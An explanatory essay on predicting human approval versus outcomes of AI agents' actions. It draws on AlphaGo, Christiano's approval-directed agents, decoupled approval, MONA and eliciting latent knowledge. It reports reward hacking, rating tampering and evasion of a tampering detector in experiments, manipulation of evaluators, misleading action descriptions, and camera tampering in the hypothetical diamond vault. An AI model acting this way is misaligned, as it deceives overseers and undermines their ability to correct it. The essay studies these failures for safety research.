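# Predicting human approval of an AI agent's actions versus predicting their outcomes

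## Two questions about one action: would people approve, and what would happen?

An AI agent is a program that acts on someone's behalf, such as by sending email, editing files, placing orders or changing code. Before it acts, the agent or the people responsible for it can judge a proposed action by predicting whether a person would approve of it or by predicting what it would cause. The two predictions mostly agree, because people tend to approve of what they expect to turn out well. But developers train models to predict approval and outcomes from different data, and even a perfectly accurate prediction of one can be badly wrong about the other.

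### Move 37

The game of Go offers a similar pair of forecasts in a setting where nobody disputes what counts as a good result. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. Professional commentators at first thought its 37th move in the second game was a mistake. In *From games to biology and beyond*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2026), recalls that about a hundred moves later the stone was where AlphaGo needed it. After the match Google, which owns DeepMind, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000, and Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page repeats the figure. Neither gives the calculation, but AlphaGo did contain a component built to estimate how likely a human was to play a given move.

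AlphaGo's policy network learned to predict human moves. Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, trained it on 30 million positions from an online Go server, with the human player's next move as the correct answer. It picked the human's move in 57.0% of positions it had never seen. They also trained a separate value network to predict who would win. When they first trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results, because a game of 150 moves contains 150 examples of human choices but only one result. They therefore trained it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that AlphaGo played against itself.

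AlphaGo chose its moves by simulating many continuations of the game. At each branch, it favoured the move with the highest total of estimated result plus a bonus proportional to the probability that the policy network gave the move. The bonus shrank each time the search revisited the move. The prediction of human play therefore guided the search early on, while the estimates of who would win increasingly determined the choice. This is how AlphaGo could play a move that the policy network gave a human only a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing.

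Predicting what people would play is similar to predicting what they would approve of, but people can admire a move they would never have found. Lee's 78th move in the fourth game had, by Google's figures, the same 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and it helped him win, so an unlikely move can still be a good one. Silver and colleagues also record an informal game in which Fan Hui, the European champion, answered AlphaGo with one move and later, in his commentary, preferred the reply that AlphaGo had predicted. The commentators' first reaction to Move 37 is much closer to the kind of approval that matters for agents, because they judged an action already proposed, with the knowledge they had.

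Among current models, too, the best at choosing well may not be the best at predicting people. Hou (2026), in *S1CogBench*, gave seven open models a card-sorting test in which the player has to work out a hidden rule that changes without warning. The best player, Nox, chose correctly 32.1% of the time, where guessing gives 25%, but its forecasts of human players' choices were worse than giving every option equal odds. The best forecaster of people was Minitaur, a model fine-tuned on records of human behaviour. However, Minitaur also played best when Hou made every model play its single most probable option, and on another task Nox was best at both playing and predicting people.

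### The two forecasts defined

Call the person whose approval counts the evaluator; a second model sometimes stands in for that person. Approval is the rating to expect from the evaluator:

A(a) = E[ rating | a, K ]

An approval predictor estimates A(a), the expected rating of an action a. This is the probability-weighted average of the ratings an evaluator might give the action, given what the evaluator knows at the time. Arbital's *Approval directed agents* presents researcher Paul Christiano's proposal for safer agents, in which the agent takes the action with the highest expected rating.

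The value of an action leaves the evaluator out:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) U(o)

The sum runs over every possible outcome o. P(o | a) is the probability that action a leads to that outcome, and the utility U(o) is a number for how good or bad that outcome is. An outcome predictor is a model that estimates these probabilities but not the utilities, which usually come from people.

The value of A depends on K, what the evaluator knows. In a user study in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), 80 volunteers made 960 decisions to approve or deny an agent's actions, each using one of four interfaces. The first omitted the action's exact arguments, and the second showed the arguments alone. The third added the policy in force and a log of the agent's earlier steps. The fourth showed the same facts as the third but linked the earlier steps to their cumulative consequence. Each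 interface puts the evaluator in a different state of knowledge, so one action can have four values of A. The value also depends on who the evaluator is. In *DelegationBench*, Pochampally (2026) asked three computer-science students whether an agent should act, ask permission, ask for a missing fact or refuse, and all three agreed on 79 of 156 scenarios.

Christiano imagines an agent deciding whether to drive over a bridge. The agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the bridge will collapse, and it believes the evaluator knows for certain whether it will. If the evaluator gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, however bad a collapse would be. Ratings reflect the stakes only if the evaluator rates a collapse far below needless caution.

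Predicting an action's outcome is less objective than it looks, because it requires an assumption about what the agent will do next. AlphaGo's value network estimated who would win if one particular version of AlphaGo played both sides. *Anticipating Social Consequences with Distributional World Models* (2026) describes a newer system that, before choosing an action, forecasts each option's immediate and final expected value and the two most probable responses to it. The final values assume that the interaction continues in the ordinary way. But the system uses its forecasts again to choose its action at every later turn, which makes the actual interaction slightly different from the predicted one.

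### How machines learn them

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to make actions that lead to more reward more likely. AlphaGo's reward was +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move before the end. The network trained this way won more than 80% of its games against the one trained only to copy people. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the total of present and future reward, so the program can learn moves that increase reward much later, even if nobody understands why they work.

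Most tasks have no final score to learn from. Developers therefore collect human ratings, often by asking which of two answers is better, and train a reward model to predict them. They then use the reward model's output as the reward for training another system, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. The reward model predicts approval, and using it as a reward is awkward because training constantly pushes the other system to raise the predicted approval.

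A world model simulates how a situation changes in response to actions, and an outcome predictor can get its probabilities by running a world model many times. Language models are now used as world models. In the shopping experiments in *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates whether the product a customer bought turns out to meet the customer's needs.

Reward hacking is scoring highly on the reward in a way that the designers would reject if they understood it. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) distinguishes cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the reward is reasonable but the environment contains a bug or loophole, though it acknowledges that the boundary is fuzzy. Predictions of approval and predictions of outcomes are both vulnerable. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a language model that writes long explanations because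 its reward model associates length with quality, which is an error in predicting approval. It also describes a drone that earns reward for network coverage by hovering near users while its battery drains dangerously. The drone's reward measured a real outcome but omitted others. A third program, which learns from stored records, prefers actions that the records never covered because it greatly overestimates their value, an error in predicting outcomes that involves no human ratings.

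### Why approval and value come apart

A rating usually mixes two things: the evaluator's own forecast of what will happen, and a judgement of the act itself. Did anyone consent to it? Is it honest? Does it break a rule? Suppose, to keep the algebra simple, that the evaluator shares the utilities U and rates on the same scale. Write B(o | a) for the probability that the evaluator gives to an outcome, and D(a) for the judgement of the act. Then

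A(a) = Σ B(o | a) U(o) + D(a)

where the sum covers only the outcomes that the evaluator thought of. Subtracting V(a) gives the gap:

A(a) − V(a) = Σ(considered) [B(o | a) − P(o | a)] U(o) − Σ(not considered) P(o | a) U(o) + D(a)

An evaluator's approval of an action can be a poor guide to its outcomes because the evaluator can hold wrong probabilities, overlook some outcomes, or care about things other than outcomes. The evaluator's beliefs also depend on how someone describes the action. The gap between approval and outcomes therefore remains even when a predictor reproduces the evaluator's rating exactly.

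An invented case makes the sizes concrete. An agent that looks after a firm's computing account proposes to delete a block of storage that seems to be unused. If nobody needs the data, the firm gains 500 dollars; if somebody does, it loses 50,000. The evaluator puts the chance of loss at 0.1%, and the expected value on that belief is

0.999 × 500 − 0.001 × 50,000 = +449.5

so the evaluator approves. The true chance is 4%:

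0.96 × 500 − 0.04 × 50,000 = −1,520

Deletions of this kind break even when the chance of loss is just under 1%. An approval predictor that returns +449.5 is perfectly accurate, but an agent that follows it loses an average of $1,520 per deletion.

The evaluator in that calculation had a wrong number, and checking past deletions might have corrected it. Suppose instead that the 0.1% was right for the only danger the evaluator considered, a file that some employee forgot about, and that the other 3.9% comes from a payroll program that reads the storage once a year. The totals are the same, but the error can't be corrected the same way, because an evaluator who has never thought of the payroll program has no estimate for it to check.

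Approval also depends on how the action is described. An evaluator who is told that the storage is "orphaned, no recent activity" may well put the risk at 0.1%. If told that nobody has inspected the contents, the same evaluator might say 2%, which makes the expected value −510, and would no longer approve. If the agent writes the description and its training rewards approval, it has an incentive to use the first wording. Liang and colleagues formalize this. A person's estimate of value after talking to an AI system is an average over their beliefs, which depend on the state of mind the conversation left them in, so the system can raise the estimate without improving anything in the world. A shopping assistant does this when it falsely promises an 8K television. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) consider evaluators who see only part of what happened. They prove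 conditions under which training on human feedback is guaranteed to produce systems that inflate their apparent performance, go to needless trouble to make an impression, or both.

Outcome predictors can make these errors too. In practice, they use an estimate of P, which can be wrong, and they may leave out some outcomes. If the firm's records end before the yearly payroll run, a model trained on them will miss the payroll program, just as the evaluator did. Its prediction may also rely on the agent's unverified description of the storage.

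The judgement of the act itself, D(a), is easiest to see when the outcome is fine. Take an agent that has to book a team dinner and needs to know who eats no meat. It has technical access to everyone's private messages, searches them, finds the answers and books a suitable restaurant. Nothing leaks, nobody is the wiser, and the dinner goes well. By any measure of results V is positive. An evaluator who knew about the search would probably still rate it badly, because nobody had agreed to it. (An evaluator who saw only the booking would rate it highly, which is K again.)

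D(a) can be included in V(a) by treating the intrusion itself as an outcome and giving "someone's messages were read without permission" a negative utility. However, an outcome predictor learns from records, which contain many costs, crashes and complaints but no violations that went unnoticed. Designers would have to add those violations deliberately.

Pochampally's benchmark gives some idea of how much consent affects people's judgements. In twelve pairs of scenarios, the context and the proposed action are identical and only the instruction changes. For example, the same calendar edit follows either a request to move a meeting or a request only to look for conflicts and report them. When the instruction no longer asked for the action, the share of the three annotators' votes for going ahead fell from 80.6% to 52.8%, though a majority of them would still have let the agent proceed with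 eight of the twelve actions. The same change made ten language models less willing to act by 78.3 to 100 percentage points. Three students are a small sample, but a model evaluating the actions in their place would have given consent far more weight than they did.

D(a) can also compensate for a bad forecast. An evaluator who believes the 0.1% figure, but holds that no agent should delete data without asking its owner, will correctly reject the storage deletion for a reason unrelated to the 4%. Many such rules probably arose from earlier accidents, in which case they reflect information about outcomes that the person applying them no longer has.

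### What nobody thought of, and when the evaluator looks

The effect on the payroll program was unforeseen because the evaluator did not consider it, though a year of access logs would have revealed it. If a flaw in the storage provider's software, unknown even to the provider, made one deletion spread to neighbouring data, that consequence would be unforeseeable, meaning that no available predictor could have forecast it when the agent chose the action. The boundary between unforeseen and unforeseeable shifts as predictors improve. AlphaGo's search could detect the strength of Move 37 when the commentators could not, so at that moment it was unforeseen. A few years earlier, when no program was that strong, it might have counted as unforeseeable.

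The distinction matters because better outcome prediction helps only with consequences that could have been foreseen but weren't. Neither forecast can account for unforeseeable consequences, so the remaining option is to choose actions that do less damage when something goes wrong. One of Pochampally's pairs contrasts deleting a file permanently with moving it to a trash folder that keeps it for 30 days. The trash folder limits the damage from mistakes that somebody notices within those 30 days, whether or not anyone could have predicted them. It would not protect the yearly payroll run, because the file would be gone before anyone noticed the mistake.

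An evaluator gives foresight approval before knowing an action's consequences, and hindsight approval after seeing them, in reality or in simulation. The commentators on Move 37 judged it during the game and again afterward, and reversed their verdict. In the formulas, hindsight adds the outcome to K. The evaluator no longer has to guess at probabilities or think of every possibility, so the first two sources of the gap shrink, while D(a) stays the same.

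Judging an action in hindsight can also mislead. The storage deletion goes well 96 times in 100, and an evaluator who looks back on one of those 96 sees 500 dollars saved and approves. The loss shows up in the average over many deletions but usually not in a single case. The evaluator also misses any harm that happens after the evaluation.

Researchers disagree about which kind of approval an agent should learn from. Liang and colleagues favour hindsight approval, with a world model simulating the consequences. They argue that even a flawed simulation can run without access to what the AI system told the user, in which case the system gains nothing by trying to distort it. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, favour foresight approval. They rank six ways of producing approval by how much each depends on the outcome. At one end, the evaluator asks only whether the action would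 help if the evaluator personally had to finish the task. Simulated outcomes fall in the middle. At the other end, the evaluator observes the real result and rewards it, which is ordinary reinforcement learning. They expect methods that depend more on the outcome to produce higher measured reward but weaker safety, because the agent can benefit from strategies that no human understood. They acknowledge that an agent that learns only from foresight approval would have found AlphaGo's Move 37 difficult, if not impossible, to learn.

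## The case for choosing actions by predicted approval

In 2014, Paul Christiano argued for agents that learn only from foresight approval. He expected such an agent to capture most of the benefits of one that pursues results, while being easier to define and more forgiving of its designers' mistakes. An agent trained this way would, however, have struggled to find Move 37.

### Arthur and Hugh

Christiano's essay on Arbital describes an agent called Arthur and a human evaluator called Hugh. For each available action, Arthur estimates the rating, from 0 to 1, that Hugh would give it if Hugh understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. Arthur then takes the action with the highest expected rating, and repeats the process at the next decision.

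Hugh doesn't normally rate Arthur's actions. Arthur predicts how Hugh would rate them, so one Hugh can oversee many Arthurs. Arthur can also predict the rating Hugh would give if he had far more time, powerful computers, a staff of assistants, or even hindsight. In the formula A(a) = E[ rating | a, K ], the designer chooses K and can include much more in it than a person usually knows when making a decision.

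Arthur needs examples from which to learn his predictions. In *Concrete approval-directed agents*, a 2016 version of the proposal on Arbital, Christiano lets the agent act without review 99 times in 100. In the remaining case, a second program examines the proposed action and may challenge it. If it does, a person scores both the proposal and the challenge as good or bad, with help from other agents of the same kind. The agent proposes a new action instead of carrying out the original one. It learns only from the scored cases, so it learns to choose as if a person were about to check every action.

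Christiano admits that the procedure limits Arthur's decisions to the lesser of his and Hugh's abilities, because Arthur acts only on ideas that look good to him and that he expects to look good to Hugh. In chess, he will pass over a winning move if Hugh would think it a blunder. If he can predict Hugh perfectly, he plays exactly as well as Hugh.

One way to raise the limit is to ask Hugh about smaller decisions. For example, he might rate how a chess program explores possible continuations rather than the move it plays. Similarly, a Go player who would have rejected Move 37 could still have approved each step of the search that found it. Christiano also wants current agents to help Hugh evaluate their successors, so that Hugh becomes more capable as Arthur improves.

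Hugh can guide the agent well without knowing everything. In Arbital's *Abstract approval-direction*, Christiano imagines an agent choosing between two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. If everything the agent knows makes box A 70% likely to be the right one, Hugh only has to reach the same 70%, and he can do that without learning where the diamond is. But he does need all of the agent's relevant evidence, which is hard to provide if the agent has just read a year of access logs. Christiano leaves open whether AI assistants could bring an evaluator up to that level of knowledge.

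### Why accept a weaker agent

An agent with a fixed goal keeps it even if its designers chose badly, and may never correct the mistake on its own. Christiano's agent, Arthur, commits to very little in advance. In a situation nobody planned for, Arthur does whatever Hugh would approve of. Hugh can also approve changes to Arthur's design, including a better evaluator. This flexibility helps only if Hugh can see what is new about the situation. He would mistake the storage deletion from the earlier example for routine tidying and approve it.

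Christiano also expects errors to do less damage when an agent chooses actions by predicted approval. If the human overseer is apathetic and rates actions after a glance, the agent does sloppy work, and somebody soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal would have a reason to hide the problem, because anyone who found it would try to change the goal. Christiano acknowledges that the approval-directed agent's mistake could also stay hidden if the overseer approved of actions that concealed it.

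In a later essay on Arbital, Christiano argues that a wide range of imperfect understandings of what people want would be good enough. An agent with any of them would ask the user what to do and avoid manipulating them, which would eventually lead it to the right behaviour. He argues that even an agent with a very crude model of people could guess that they wouldn't approve of an action that kills them. He concedes that such agents have only as much foresight as their users, and suggests that this is partly why they are robust.

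Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that a predictor trained on examples would learn what Hugh actually approves of. After training on thousands of sensible actions that Hugh approved, a program might infer that he approves of whatever maximises expected utility, but define utility in its own way. This rule could fit every ordinary case, but in an extraordinary one, the action that maximises utility by the program's definition might kill Hugh, and the program would confidently predict his approval.

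Christiano replies that this would be a comically bad prediction of a human, though he acknowledges that the error may seem obvious only because humans are good at predicting each other. People often talk about which actions would be catastrophic, so a program that can connect what people say with what they approve of has plenty of evidence about which actions to avoid. It also doesn't have to predict approval correctly in a bizarre case, as long as it can detect that its prediction is uncertain.

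In the comments on Arbital, Ryan Carey raises a problem that is harder to answer. Actions close to good ones may well be good if the agent picks from things people normally do, but Arthur searches for the action with the highest predicted rating. Suppose his predictor is excellent on average, nearly right about 999,999 actions in a million, but rates the last one, a disaster, far too high. Someone choosing at random would almost never pick the disaster, but Arthur would pick it whenever its inflated rating was the highest.

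In another exchange on Arbital, Christiano discusses an agent whose user asks it to paint all the cars pink. The agent treats the request as evidence about which individual steps the user would approve of, and how much a step helps get the cars painted is only one consideration. Christiano would have people reject plans with huge side effects and let the agent learn from the rejections. He thinks how well this would work is an empirical question. Yudkowsky worries that experiments might not answer it in time. A system can look perfect on test problems that resemble its training problems, but that isn't evidence of how it will handle the unfamiliar cases that matter most. A convincing test would need cases that are unlike the training data but for which people still know the right answer.

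### A good rating already contains a forecast

In the earlier bridge example, Arthur's choice depends heavily on how Hugh rates actions. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and any other action a 0, Arthur drives across despite the 1% chance of collapse. He would do so at any chance below 50%, because these ratings reflect only which action is more likely to be the best.

Now suppose that Hugh gives +1 for a safe crossing, −1,000 for a collapse and −1 for waiting. Driving then scores

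0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−1,000) = −9.01

and Arthur waits. With these ratings, he drives only if the chance of collapse is below about 0.2%, or one in 500.

Christiano's other remedy is for Hugh to rate actions by what Arthur knew at the time. Even if Hugh is certain the bridge will hold, he rates Arthur badly for driving across it without knowing that. Christiano recommends using both remedies, which he says are easier to apply if Hugh understands what Arthur is thinking and which possibilities Arthur is considering.

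The −9.01 depends on both Hugh's valuation of an outcome, −1,000, and Arthur's forecast that it has a 1% chance of happening. A good approval rating therefore already includes an outcome forecast. Choosing actions by approval still requires that forecast, but it can influence the agent's choice only through what Hugh would say.

Christiano mentions a practical handicap of predicting approval, which is that records of what users approve of are far scarcer than records of what actions cause. He considers this an ordinary machine-learning problem, and describes a case where approval data was easy to get. He had written a program that had to choose between two methods at each step of a calculation, using a mediocre rule of thumb. He could instead have labelled some examples with the method he preferred and trained a model to predict his choice. The shortage may also matter less than it seems,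 because an agent can learn how often bridges collapse from plentiful outcome data, and needs approval data mainly to learn how bad Hugh would consider a collapse.

The AI researcher Richard Ngo has argued against myopic training, in which an agent learns to maximise only the immediate rating and the evaluator has to consider later consequences. In ordinary reinforcement learning, people only have to recognise a good result and the agent works out which actions led to it, whereas myopic training requires the evaluator to know the value of each action in advance. AlphaGo's reward was a simple rule about who won. Ngo estimates that the project would have taken years or decades longer if its developers had first needed to understand the advantages of every move.

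Ngo also argues that myopic training doesn't by itself stop an agent from making long-term plans. Let M(s, a) be the evaluator's rating of action a in situation s, let s′ be the situation that follows, and let γ be the factor by which an agent discounts rewards one step later. For any set of ratings M, there is a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

where the maximum is the rating of the best action available next. An agent that maximises the discounted total of these rewards will value every action exactly as the evaluator rated it. Suppose the evaluator gives an action an 8, the best action after it would get a 10, and γ is 0.9. The reward for the action is 8 − 9 = −1. An agent that plans ahead adds that −1 to the discounted 9 it can get next, and also arrives at 8. If long-term planning helps an agent to maximise the rewards, it will also help an agent to predict the ratings.

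Defenders of approval accept most of this but reply that people make less dangerous mistakes when they rate actions than when they write rewards. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person rating each action would soon have disapproved of the circling. Ngo responds that if the evaluator of a berry-gathering agent approves of whatever will lead to more berries, the agent will learn to acquire power and resources to get them, just as it would if it earned a reward for each berry. The defenders say that the evaluator would disapprove as soon as the agent tried to take over the world to get more berries.

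Much of the dispute depends on whether people can judge an action without estimating its consequences. In some cases they clearly can. An evaluator can object to an agent reading private messages without predicting any harm, and the D(a) term in the earlier formula represents this kind of objection. But D(a) can't be used to work out which Go move wins. Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for tasks where skill consists of finding actions whose value nobody can yet see, and weakest where the main concern is to keep the agent within limits that people already recognise.

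### Present and future evaluators

The equivalence between rewards and ratings holds only if the agent can't influence the evaluator. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes a passage in which Yudkowsky argues that human evaluators can be manipulated. He also says they make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns their feedback faithfully learns the errors as well. He claims that a system that perfectly maximised the rewards people assign would kill them.

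Whether this applies to Arthur depends on which version of Hugh he tries to please. *Stable Pointers to Value II* (Demski, 2018) starts with a program that predicts the reward it will receive and acts to maximise it. Such a program has an incentive to hack whatever supplies the reward, which Demski calls the easy problem of wireheading. The solution is for the program to judge its plans with its current scoring rule. A plan to rewrite the rule to always give full marks would normally score badly under the current one.

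A hard problem arises when an agent's score depends on how much a human likes its plan, because the agent can then manipulate the human. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a personal assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are. The assistant could learn to change the user's preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy, or to encourage a general habit of giving high ratings.

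Demski suggests that approval-directed agents avoid this by maximising approval of each individual action, instead of planning to maximise approval overall. Byrnes (2026), in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, illustrates the difference using a plan to brainwash the evaluator. The plan scores very well if the agent maximises the evaluation that a future human will give, because the brainwashed human will be delighted, but it scores terribly if the present human evaluates it.

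By the same reasoning, hindsight approval has a drawback, because the action may have changed the evaluator by the time they have lived through its consequences and rate it. Foresight approval avoids that problem, but the evaluator must rate the action without the information that its consequences would have provided.

Even a present evaluator has to look at the plan, and in Arbital's account of abstract approval-direction, Christiano warns that training could produce actions whose description alone distorts a person's judgement. He reports that some safety researchers consider this a fatal flaw. His 2016 proposal relies on other AI systems to warn the evaluator. He had already dropped a similar safeguard, in which a slightly less intelligent program filtered what the evaluator saw, because he realised that the more capable systems might be able to communicate with the filter.

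### Asking about an action the agent doesn't take

Having a person rate each action before the agent carries it out would prevent the action from affecting its own rating, but it would be impractically slow. Uesato and colleagues, a DeepMind team that included Ngo, propose a more practical method called decoupled approval. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its current policy, the rule that gives its probability of choosing each action. It carries out one, asks for a rating of the other, and learns only from that rating.

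Suppose an agent can do its work, which deserves a rating of 1, or tamper with the file that stores its ratings, which deserves 0. Tampering adds 10 to any rating stored at that moment. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken records 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. With decoupled approval, let p be the probability that the agent tampers at a given step. The average recorded ratings are

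question about working: 1 + 10p

question about tampering: 0 + 10p

Working scores 1 higher than tampering for any value of p. Tampering still corrupts the ratings, but it raises both actions' ratings equally, so the agent has no incentive to tamper more. Farquhar and colleagues later proved a theorem about the incentives MONA creates, which also relies on foresight approval.

The proof for decoupled approval assumes that the corruption is the same for every question. If tampering raised only the ratings of tampering itself, its average would be 10p, where p is the probability that the agent tampers, and the other average would be 1. Tampering would then have the higher average whenever the agent did it more than a tenth of the time. Uesato and colleagues call such actions self-aggrandizing. They acknowledge that their assumption is too strong for many real settings, but suspect that the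 method can still work if such actions are rare enough.

The researchers tested the method in a simulated 3D world where an agent collects apples. Each small apple is worth 1 point. A large apple behind a locked door is worth 10, and collecting it ends the episode. The agent receives its feedback through pairs of blocks. The distance between the blocks in a pair represents a number, which the agent can change by pushing or throwing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the recorded feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

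| How the agent learned | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| True rewards that the agent couldn't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent in the last row gained nothing by moving the blocks, so its 6% was presumably accidental. The agent with the tampering detector learned to evade it by moving each block a little at a time. Most of the improvement came from using approval rather than from decoupling. The agent that asked about its own actions tampered when blocks were on its route, but it didn't seek them out. A second learning algorithm showed the same pattern, with tampering in 26% of episodes using ordinary approval and 12% using decoupled approval.

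The approval in these experiments came from a network, not a person. The network had learned from the true rewards to estimate the total return from each action, so the evaluator was itself an outcome predictor. The results show that decoupling can protect good ratings from interference, but not whether a person could supply good ratings. Uesato and colleagues point out that decoupling may make this harder, because the evaluator has to imagine the results of an action the agent never took.

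Another of Ngo's objections applies even if nobody can tamper with the ratings. Imagine an agent that writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and gets a rating for each paragraph. It plans a book that contains propaganda in favour of AI. To judge the opening paragraph properly, the evaluator has to predict the rest of the book, and a detailed enough prediction will include the propaganda. The evaluator may find it persuasive and rate the opening more highly. A vaguer prediction would be safer, but an evaluator who can't predict details also can't guide an agent that is building a rocket, where an early choice of bolt may matter months later. An evaluator might be able to predict enough to judge the rocket but not enough to be persuaded by the propaganda. Ngo thinks this is unlikely but has no experimental evidence for it.

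### What the stand-in doesn't understand

Demski asks how anyone can trust a learned model of human evaluation, and how approval-directed agents can compete with systems that plan ahead. Byrnes develops both problems. A person considers several plans per second on an ordinary day, or millions a year, and a useful AI system would consider far more. No human could inspect them all, so a learned model has to evaluate them. Byrnes asks what happens when the model's judgements differ from the human's.

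Byrnes turns Demski's question about competitiveness into one about knowledge. Suppose an AI system that is inventing new nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The human doesn't know what it means, so a faithful imitation of the human can't tell whether the plan is any good. This is the same lesser-ability limit, but inside the system's own reasoning. Simulating a human also differs from reporting what the model has learned, because an accurate simulation reproduces the human's ignorance.

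A commenter on Byrnes's post suggests rewarding the system for explanations that the simulated human can understand. The system must have built the new concept out of others, some of which may be familiar to the human. If no explanation works, the human should reject the plan, as a sensible person would reject pseudoscience. Christiano's 2016 proposal similarly depends on the hope that AI systems can learn to explain their choices nearly as well as they make them. He admits that this is a lot to expect even of a program that flies a drone, since it is much easier to train one to fly well than to explain why a particular control movement was right.

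Byrnes thinks approval-directed agents might be possible because he sees something like them in human pride, though he doesn't think Christiano's methods for making the evaluator more capable will work. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty, and Alex takes pride in being honest. Alex could trick Hugh into thinking Alex is honest, and the real Hugh would later approve. But the Hugh in Alex's imagination is appalled as soon as Alex thinks of the plan, so the plan feels bad and Alex is less likely to carry it out. The imagined Hugh corresponds to the present evaluator in Demski's contrast. Byrnes attributes the good feeling of pride to an innate drive he calls Approval Reward. He allows that other motives may outweigh it, and says he doesn't know whether the analogy leads to a safe design.

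The researcher Wei Dai questioned how much the analogy proves. He suggested that the cleverest people may go into mathematics because others can check their work, and avoid fields such as philosophy and long-term strategy, where good ideas are hard for others to recognise. If so, the need for approval limits people as it would limit AI systems, and human success doesn't show that anyone can overcome the limit. Byrnes replied that he meant only that people can take pride in living up to a role model who is dead or fictional and can't supervise them. If a few people sometimes act this way, then a brain can work like that.

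Dai then asked what would correct the imagined approval if it diverged from what is actually good. A dead or fictional role model can't object, and Byrnes offered no mechanism, saying that his post contained no plan for building a safe system. Christiano's 2016 proposal includes a partial mechanism, because a real person scores some of the agent's proposals. Those scores could correct a predictor that no longer matches Hugh, but not Hugh's own mistakes. If he has never thought of the payroll program, the predicted rating and his real rating will agree, and nobody will learn that both were wrong until the payroll fails to run.

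## What each forecast leaves out: arguments about unforeseen consequences

Suppose an agent could delete either of two storage blocks that have the same size and label and show no recent activity. Deleting the first would save the firm $500 because nobody needs it. The payroll program reads the second once a year, so deleting that one would cost the firm $50,000. An evaluator who sees only the size, label and activity will rate both deletions the same, so a perfect approval predictor will forecast the same rating for both.

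In the earlier notation, if the evaluator's knowledge K doesn't distinguish action a from action b, then A(a) = A(b), however far apart V(a) and V(b) are. More training data won't help an approval predictor separate the two, because the evaluator rates them the same. A model that rated the payroll deletion lower would predict approval less accurately. An outcome predictor with a year of access logs could easily tell the two actions apart.

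Giving the evaluator more knowledge is the obvious remedy, but it only partly solves the problem. More time to think helps an evaluator who has the facts but hasn't connected them. Someone who knows that payroll runs every January, and on which server, might realise after an hour that the second block matters. But thinking won't reveal the contents of a log the evaluator never opened. An assistant could fetch the log, but only if somebody thinks to look for it. Even with a complete forecast of the consequences, the evaluator could use only the parts they understood, which is the lesser-ability limit again.

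### The diamond vault

A predictor may contain the missing fact even if no one can extract it. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. One model uses camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted videos look good, and a second model learns to predict their judgements. The system then searches for the actions with the best-looking predicted video.

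Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The video would still show a diamond on its pedestal and people would still approve, so both predictions would be correct even though the real diamond was gone.

The first model must have represented the tampering somewhere in its calculations to predict the footage correctly. The researchers therefore consider training a "reporter", an added component that reads those calculations and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People can give reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to learn from those and then answer questions about harder ones.

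Two different reporters would fit the easy cases perfectly. The direct translator converts what the predictor has computed into human terms, and the human simulator predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the video would fool a person, and the training data contains no such cases. If the people who label the data make occasional mistakes, the human simulator fits the data better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

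Christiano and colleagues try to use better training data to distinguish a reporter that answers truthfully from one that simulates a human observer. One idea is to have a person operate the vault, deliberately fool other people and then label the result truthfully. Suppose the camera software has 100 flaws that a person could discover. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks numbers 12, 17 and 90 and finds nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer would give a wrong answer in training. A reporter that simulates a more thorough observer, who checks all 100, would pass but would still miss an attack based on a property of transistors that no human knows about.

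AI assistants could teach people about transistors, which would improve the labels again. The researchers object that explaining knowledge may take far more computation than acquiring it. For example, a model that can explain why a particular protein folds as it does might take much more computation to train than one that only predicts how proteins fold. People's understanding would then always lag behind what the predictor had learned.

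These examples show that each training method could fail, but not how often. The researchers reject any method for which they can describe a plausible failure, because they want one that still works when AI systems are much more capable than people. In a later contest they held, some entrants proposed rewarding reporters that respond to what is really happening. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates this with two worlds that look identical on camera, though the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator gives the same answers in both. But a reporter could pass a test for different answers by changing an irrelevant detail while still saying that the diamond is safe.

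Experiments on language models give some grounds for optimism. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained models to make systematic errors whenever the name Bob appeared in a prompt. Simple classifiers that read the models' internal activity could still usually recover the correct answer. But the researchers could check the classifiers against known correct answers, which nobody could do for a theft that people can't detect.

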